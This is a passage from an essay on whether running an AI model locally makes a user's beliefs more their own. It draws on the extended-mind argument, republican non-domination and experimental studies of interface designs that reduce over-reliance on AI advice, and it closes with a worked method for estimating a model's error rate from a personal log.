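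This dispute does little to distinguish the man's case from the subscriber's. If reliability is enough for authority, two copies of the same model have equal authority wherever they run. If authority also requires beliefs or understanding, neither copy has authority. If the subscriber is taking a company's word because a company trained her chatbot, the man probably is too, since most people who run a model at home did not train it.

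### Could the model be part of his mind?

The third premise must mean more than that the man legally owns the model. He also owns his newspaper, and he still takes the reporter's word for what is in it. The premise would be more convincing if the model had somehow become part of his own mind, because then he wouldn't be taking anyone else's word.

*The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers 1998) gives the best-known argument that things outside the head can be part of a mind. It describes Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up its address on 53rd Street and goes there. Inga, whose memory is normal, remembers the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, and that Otto did too, because his notebook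 does for him what memory does for her.

In "The Extended Mind", Clark and Chalmers identify four features that make Otto's notebook such a clear case of belief stored outside the head, although they are unsure whether the fourth is necessary. An AI assistant has some of these features.

| Feature | Otto's notebook | The man's model | The subscriber's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| He or she rarely acts without consulting it | Yes | Depends on his habits | Depends on her habits |
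| The information is easy to get at | Yes | Yes, even offline | Yes, while the service is working |
| He or she automatically accepts what it contains | Yes | Only if he stops checking | Only if she stops checking |
| He or she consciously accepted the information in the past | Yes | Not if the answer is new | Not if the answer is new |

Clark and Chalmers thought that the internet would probably fail these conditions but that certain files on a person's own computer might meet them. A file stores information, whereas a model composes new answers, so their point about files may not apply to the man. Ownership is also not one of the conditions. They suggest that a waiter who knows a customer well might store the customer's beliefs about their favourite meals, even though the customer doesn't own the waiter.

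The third condition is a problem for anyone who hopes that owning a model will protect their judgment, because automatically accepting what a source says is very close to epistemic deference. If the man stops checking his model's answers, the model becomes a better candidate for being part of his mind rather than something he only consults, but he also becomes less likely to catch its mistakes.

People don't check their memories every time they use them, and Inga wouldn't think any better if she doubted every address she remembered before walking to 53rd Street. But she had already accepted the address, either when a friend told her about the exhibition or earlier, whereas the man had never considered his model's answer about ibuprofen until it appeared on the screen. People also sometimes sense that a memory is unreliable. They may not sense this about a tool, since searching online can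 make them overestimate what they could explain without the internet.

A better reply is that the man could check the leaflet once, save what it says about ibuprofen in a file, and have the model look it up there. He would then be much more like Otto. This works only if the model repeats the file accurately. The subscriber could also keep a similar file.

Even if the model did become part of his mind, its answers could be false. Clark and Chalmers imagine a Twin Otto who has written 51st Street in his notebook by mistake. On their account, he goes to the wrong street because he believes the museum is there, and that false belief is as much his own as Otto's true belief is Otto's.

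### Credit for work done with a personalised model

Ordinary people seem to think that a model can make a piece of work more someone's own, at least if it learned from that person's earlier work. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 1,802 people in four countries (*Credit and blame for AI–generated content*). Each participant read about Robin, who produced a blog post, skimmed it and published it. In some versions Robin used a standard language model, in others one trained further on Robin's own writing, and in others no AI. The post then either helped many people or spread harmful disinformation, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how much credit or blame Robin deserved.

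| Country | People | Extra credit with the personalised model | Extra blame with the personalised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 448 | 14.3 | 1.8 |
| United States | 463 | 17.6 | −2.7 |
| Singapore | 288 | 17.6 | 3.7 |
| China | 603 | 5.1 | 5.3 |

These figures compare the personalised model with the standard one. The extra credit was statistically significant everywhere except China. The extra blame was significant only in China, and it was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for people's experience with language models and their attitudes to technology.

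People also gave Robin almost as much credit for using the personalised model as for writing the post without AI. The difference was between 4 and 7 points in the three countries with usable data, and was not significant in any of them. One participant explained, "It's Robin's own work that the LLM [is] based on".

This is evidence of how people assign credit, but not of whether they are right to assign it that way. The experiment also didn't test self-hosting, since Robin could have personalised a model through a company's service. And participants judged credit for a useful post, not whether Robin, who had only skimmed it, had good reason to believe what was in it.

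The participants' reasoning wouldn't apply well to the man with the sore back. A model trained on his letters might use his favourite phrases when it answers a question about ibuprofen. But unless his letters discuss blood pressure tablets, the medical part of the answer doesn't come from his earlier thinking.

People held Robin about equally responsible for the harmful post whichever model had written it. *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing* (2025) similarly argues that researchers who outsource their thinking to AI enhancements are no less responsible for mistakes in the result, though they may sometimes share that responsibility with the designers.

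### Independence as freedom from someone else's power

So far the argument has treated independence as self-reliance, or working things out without relying on others. Zagzebski thinks people are wrong to equate self-reliance with autonomy. Independence also has a political sense, which fits the man with the laptop much better.

In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that people are unfree when someone else has the power to interfere in their choices at will, even if that person never uses it. A slave with a kind master may do what he likes all day, but only because the master lets him. Pettit calls the absence of such power non-domination. He was writing mainly about choices, but the idea extends fairly easily to beliefs. The first premise would then be that a belief is someone's own only if nobody else has unchecked power over how they came to hold it.

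This version gives the man a real advantage. The subscriber's provider can change her chatbot's answers without asking her, and she depends on its restraint even if it never does so. Evidence that hidden political arguments barely change people's minds doesn't answer this complaint, which is about the provider having the power, not how well it works. Clark and Chalmers would add that if someone's tools can be part of their mind, interfering with those tools may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

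Such power matters more when people defer. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, a review of Zagzebski's 2012 book, reports that in her account a person's reason for believing an authority doesn't depend on what the authority says. If the subscriber's chatbot had told her the opposite about ibuprofen, she would have had just as much reason to believe it. Anyone who can change the chatbot's answers can therefore change the beliefs of everyone who defers to it, while someone who always reads the leaflet has less to fear. Local control matters most to the people who defer most, though it doesn't make them defer less.

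It also doesn't remove everyone's power, since the man may still depend on whoever updates the program that runs his model. The model's developers, however, have no continuing power over the copy on his laptop. Any bias they left in it can still mislead him, but only as a book can mislead readers after its author has died.

People can also limit power without owning the thing it controls. Pettit would limit the power of governments by making them answer to laws and to citizens who can contest their decisions. A provider that had to announce its changes, keep old versions available and let outsiders inspect its hidden instructions would have less unchecked power over the subscriber. She would gain some of the man's independence and keep the more accurate model.

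## Which designs help users judge for themselves?

Limits on a provider's power would protect the subscriber from interference, but both she and the man with the laptop could still believe a wrong answer that nobody had interfered with. Some researchers have tried to prevent this by changing how an assistant gives advice, for example by making people answer the question themselves first or adding a warning.

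Judging these remedies requires both the share of wrong advice that people follow and the share of good advice that they reject. A design that made people ignore the assistant completely would stop them from following wrong advice, but they would also reject all the good advice. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI that was right 75% of the time presented its advice in four ways. Between the first and the last, people went from rejecting 32% of the good advice to rejecting 23%, but they also went from following 56% of the wrong advice to following 64%. The presentation affected how much people followed the AI, but not how well they told its good advice from its bad.

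### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* designs stop people from accepting an answer before they have thought about it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of them in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested a swap and gave reasons, but it picked the wrong ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some people had to choose before seeing the suggestion, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. Others saw it immediately.

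When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately chose the same wrong ingredient 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those who had to think first. Forced thinking also raised the share who found the right ingredient on these meals from 8% to 27%, but the share was 49% among people who had no AI.

Across all the meals, though, the two groups did about equally well (56% and 57%), so forced thinking must have made people slightly worse when the AI was right. Working back from the averages, they found the right ingredient on roughly 67% of those meals, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. Because the AI was right on three quarters of the meals, this small loss cancelled out most of the large gain on the rest.

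People found the system more complex when it forced them to think, and they rated the designs that reduced over-reliance most the least favourably. The benefits were greater, on average, for people who enjoy mental effort. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to waiting.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested a different kind of forced thinking using advice from GPT-4o. They asked 400 people to answer two reasoning questions from the American law school admission test and to estimate how many beans or sweets were in each of two photographed jars. Everyone answered alone, saw the advice and answered again. One group received hints that led towards an answer without stating it. The other groups received a full answer, either on its own, with a reminder to verify it, or with the model's least certain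 words highlighted.

| What people saw | Law questions: wrong advice followed | Law questions: good advice rejected | Jars: wrong advice followed | Jars: good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 56% | 34% | 85% | 9% |
| Hints only | 37% | 42% | 57% | 33% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% | 77% | 7% |
| Reminder to verify | 44% | 29% | 78% | 9% |

(For the jars, these figures count any move towards the advice as following it, and advice as wrong if it was no better than the person's own estimate.)

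Hints made people less likely to follow wrong advice in both tasks. In the jar task, hints also made people reject much more good advice, perhaps because they had to finish the calculation themselves to find out what the advice was. These people also took longer and rated the advice as less helpful than people who received ordinary answers did.

The top row shows that answering first is not enough protection by itself. People in that group had all answered alone before seeing the advice, and they still followed more than half of the wrong advice on the law questions. Some of the changed answers did no harm, because only 36% of first answers were right and people could switch from one wrong answer to another.

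Forced thinking had less effect in a test closer to office work. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review a language model's plans and drafts for writing tasks, some with a planted mistake. Before giving a final verdict, some had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to say what would happen if a key step failed, some did both and some did neither.

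According to the paper's abstract, identifying assumptions reduced over-reliance most effectively, but it was significantly better only than the question about a failed step. None of the exercises significantly changed how often people accepted faulty work or rejected sound work, compared with doing no exercise. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, those who identified assumptions even had lower estimated odds of a correct verdict than those who did nothing extra. Participants thought the question about a failed step was more helpful, although those who answered it accepted the most faulty work.

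Forced thinking can also fail outside writing tasks. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes an experiment with 373 people in which three versions of forced thinking did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Raees and Papangelis list forced thinking among the methods that improve reliance, but on this evidence it helps in some tasks and not in others.

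### Showing the evidence

An assistant can also show people the documents behind its answer. If the man's model displayed the relevant lines of the leaflet next to its answer about ibuprofen, he could check the answer without getting up. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out oneself.

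In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) tested this with 208 people and an open-weight model small enough to run at home. The model judged whether eight claims were true and got half of them wrong. For each claim, people could open two documents in the same window, then either use the model's verdict or say that they needed to do more research. Some people saw only the verdict and a percentage for the model's certainty, some also saw an explanation of the verdict, and the rest also saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain.

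People used 36% of the wrong verdicts and turned down 27% of the right ones. The explanations made no significant difference to either figure. These results compare well with those for the law questions, but the tasks were very different, and participants could ask for more research without penalty. Every group could open the documents, so the experiment can't show how much the documents helped.

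It does show that people will read evidence if it is easy to reach. Almost two thirds of participants opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. But giving people an explanation can make them less likely to read the evidence. Of the participants without one, 83% opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that had one.

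People seemed to like having the evidence and said they used it more than anything else on the screen. Their main complaint was that the researchers had removed the names of the sources. Some judged a document's reliability by whether it contained statistics, which is a poor test because false claims can include numbers too.

### Saying how sure the model is

If a model could flag its doubtful answers, people would know which ones to check. But Ibrahim and colleagues point out that language models can't yet reliably estimate how likely they are to be wrong.

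An unreliable statement of certainty can still influence whom people believe. Warren and colleagues chose their claims so that the model was right equally often when its certainty was high and when it was low, which meant the certainty percentage gave people no help in finding its mistakes. People still used 63% of the high-certainty verdicts and 47% of the low-certainty ones.

Highlighting doubtful words worked no better in Bo and colleagues' experiment. On the law questions, people followed wrong advice less often (38% instead of 56%) but seemed to reject good advice more often (48% instead of 34%), though the second difference could be due to chance. With the jars, highlighting changed neither figure significantly. It was also the least popular of the three remedies, since people who saw it found the advice less accurate, helpful and reassuring.

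Words may work better than colours. Warren and colleagues cite research in which opening an answer with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced over-reliance, although they don't say whether it also made people reject good answers. People may not notice subtler expressions of doubt. In *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026), 115 people saw 15 invented medical conversations and generally thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative.

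A model can also decline to answer. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, had people make a series of personal finance decisions with an AI that advised on either all of them or only some. People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice when the AI was selective, apparently because they had less of it to weigh against their own opinions, while others tended to accept less.

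All the advice in this experiment was appropriate, so the selective AI led the first group to reject good advice less often and probably led the second to reject it more often. The experiment couldn't measure over-reliance because there was no wrong advice to follow. The AI also withheld advice at random, whereas a useful one would withhold advice that was likely to be wrong.

### A permanent warning

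A warning doesn't require the user to do anything, so it adds little effort but is easy to ignore. Bo and colleagues reminded people to verify the answer because the model might not have enough information about their situation. On the law questions, this reminder worked better than the more elaborate remedies because people followed less wrong advice without rejecting more good advice. But this was the only one of twelve comparisons in which a remedy significantly improved the balance between these two errors, so the result could easily be luck. People also rated the advice as less helpful when it came with the reminder.

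The standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes had little effect in a trial with 186 medical students. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) asked students to choose between two diagnoses, then showed them advice, supposedly from ChatGPT, favouring the one they had not chosen. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

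The cases fitted both diagnoses, so the trial measured how readily students took advice, not whether they relied on it too much or rejected good advice. Students took so little advice that a warning could hardly reduce it further. The estimate of the warning's effect was also imprecise. Given the results, the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them.

Other evidence on warnings is no more encouraging. In Denecke and Gabarron's survey, disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people said they would seek a second opinion, though the conversations also differed in other ways. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which teaching people to be wary of AI reduced their general trust in it but did not reduce the influence of its false claims. This makes it less likely that the missing warning explains much of the German students'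 and employees' trust in their university's chatbot. People may also stop noticing a warning they see every day, but none of these studies lasted long enough to test this.

### Arguing the other side

An assistant can give the case against its own answer. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tried this with doctors diagnosing invented patients and with other people answering science questions. After each diagnosis or question, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI. The doctors accepted 26% of its misdiagnoses when their trust was high, but 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low, but 40% at other times.

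The researchers therefore had the AI argue against its own answer when users' trust was high, which reduced over-reliance. When trust was low, the AI argued for its answer, which made users less likely to reject good advice. Using both methods reduced the two kinds of mistake combined by up to 38% and raised accuracy by up to 20%. Forced pauses reduced only over-reliance.

These are the most promising results of any remedy, but each group had only 20 doctors or 30 other people. The method also depends on knowing how much someone trusts the AI at that moment. Srinivasan and Thomason found that software couldn't judge this well enough from people's behaviour, so the man would have to keep telling his assistant how much he trusted it.

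An assistant that argues with its user can also persuade them of something false. *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026) reports that a model's counterarguments could reverse people's judgments about moral dilemmas that had no right answer. People were more likely to change their minds if they felt less sure of their judgment or found the dilemma harder. They may have thought more carefully, or just deferred to the model's second opinion instead of its first.

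Some people also find the arguing tiresome. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), groups made decisions while a language model played devil's advocate. One junior member was glad not to be the only person who disagreed. Another thought that if the outcome would be the same, "it's better to use less energy" and decide without the AI.

About a fifth of the people in Skjuve and colleagues' survey of customised assistants had asked for pushback of this kind. If the man tells his model always to disagree with him, he learns nothing when it does, because it would have disagreed whatever he said. He would learn more by asking for the strongest reason its own answer might be wrong and then looking that reason up.

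### What can an owner add?

Most of these remedies don't require a local model. The subscriber can write down her own answer before asking and add a standing instruction to argue the other side. The table separates the measures researchers have tested from those that only seem reasonable.

| Measure | Evidence | Can a subscriber do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Answering before seeing the advice | Tested, with mixed results | Yes |
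| Having the model argue against its own answer | Tested in short experiments, but not as a standing instruction | Yes |
| Getting a second opinion | Raees and Papangelis list it as helpful | Yes, from another service |
| Keeping one version of the model | Only reasonable | Only if the provider allows it |
| Keeping a log of checked answers | Only reasonable | Yes, but the provider may change the model |
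| Making a safeguard hard to remove | Only reasonable | Only if the provider offers it |

A second opinion is most useful when it comes from a model with different weaknesses. Suppose two models each get 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on a wrong answer only 1% of the time. If they learned the same errors, that could rise to as much as 10%, and the second model would then add nothing. The man can easily keep several models on his laptop, but he may not know which were trained on the same material.

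Ownership most clearly adds the ability to enforce a rule. The man could set up his software to hide any answer about medicines until he had typed his own, or to show the leaflet before the model's explanation. The subscriber can follow the same rules but has to remember to do so.

An owner can also delete a rule as soon as it annoys him, and the evidence suggests he will want to. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study gave the worst ratings to the designs that protected them most. An owner who keeps only the features he enjoys could gradually remove the ones that protect him.

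Providers face a similar temptation because they want to keep their customers. O'Donnell's *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors* quotes Pat Pataranutaporn, an MIT researcher, who thinks that dropping medical disclaimers makes people worry less about false advice and use the products more. Losing the warnings may not matter much, since they seem to do little, but a company with that incentive would have even less reason to add a 30-second wait.

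Defaults matter because someone who installs a local chat program starts with the settings its makers chose. If it answers immediately and shows no sources, he has less protection than a subscriber whose provider shows them, until he changes the settings. The program could instead ask on first use whether he wants to give his own answer before seeing its answer to questions about health or money. Limiting the rule to those subjects would make it less irritating, so he might leave it on.

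He could bind himself in advance by making the rule hard to remove. His wife could choose the password for the settings, or the software could delay any change by a day, when he might no longer be annoyed. He could still open another program or ask a chatbot on his phone, but that would take extra effort. An organisation can bind its staff more firmly. The nurse whose hospital runs its own model can't remove a safeguard, although the hospital's managers can. All of this is inferred from what people dislike, and nobody in the experiments above had the chance to switch a safeguard off.

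### An owner's error log

People need a way to find out how often their assistant is wrong, and their own confidence is a poor guide. On Bo and colleagues' law questions, people's confidence rose more when they wrongly followed or wrongly rejected the AI's advice than when they made the right choice.

The man could keep a log instead. Suppose he saves every factual answer his model gives him for three months, picks 50 at random and checks them against leaflets, reference books and other sources outside the model. He picks at random because he would miss the convincing mistakes if he checked only the answers that looked odd. He finds that 6 of the 50 are wrong, or 12%.

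The true error rate could be higher or lower, because another 50 answers might have included 3 mistakes or 10. A standard way to work out a 95% interval, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the share of wrong answers (0.12), n is the number checked (50) and z is 1.96. The result is about 6% to 24%. So his model probably gets between one in 17 and one in four of such questions wrong.

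That is imprecise but enough for many decisions. Suppose a check takes two minutes and always catches a mistake. At an error rate of 12%, checking is worthwhile if a mistake would be worse for him than losing about 17 minutes (2 / 0.12). The threshold is about 8 minutes at 24% and about 33 minutes at 6%. So wherever in the interval the true rate lies, he can skip the check when he asks how long a film is, and he should read the leaflet when he asks about ibuprofen.

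The log doesn't justify trusting any particular answer, or answers to the kinds of question he rarely asks. Its overall error rate may also hide large differences between subjects. Suppose 30 of the 50 answers were about cooking, with 1 wrong, and 20 were about medicines, with 5 wrong. The model's error rate on medicines would be 25%, with an interval of about 11% to 47%. The overall rate of 12% would make the model look much safer to use for questions about his back than it is.

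If he updates the model, he has to start counting again, because the 50 answers came from the old version. He may not notice from a quick look that the new one is worse. If the update doubled the error rate from 12% to 24%, he would need to check about 160 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

He can save some work by asking the new version his 50 old questions, and he can go back to the old file if the new one does worse. The subscriber could repeat her questions too, but she may not be able to return to the old version. Neither of them should tailor their instructions to the test questions, because the assistant could then pass the test without being any better at other questions.

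The log would be even more useful if he also wrote down his own answer first and whether he ended up believing the model. He could then see how often he accepted its mistakes and how often he rejected its good answers. But he would learn about himself much more slowly than about the model. If he believed 4 of the 6 wrong answers, his over-reliance rate would be 67%, with an interval of about 30% to 90%. To measure it to within 10 percentage points, he would need about 85 wrong answers, which means checking around 700 answers at this error rate.
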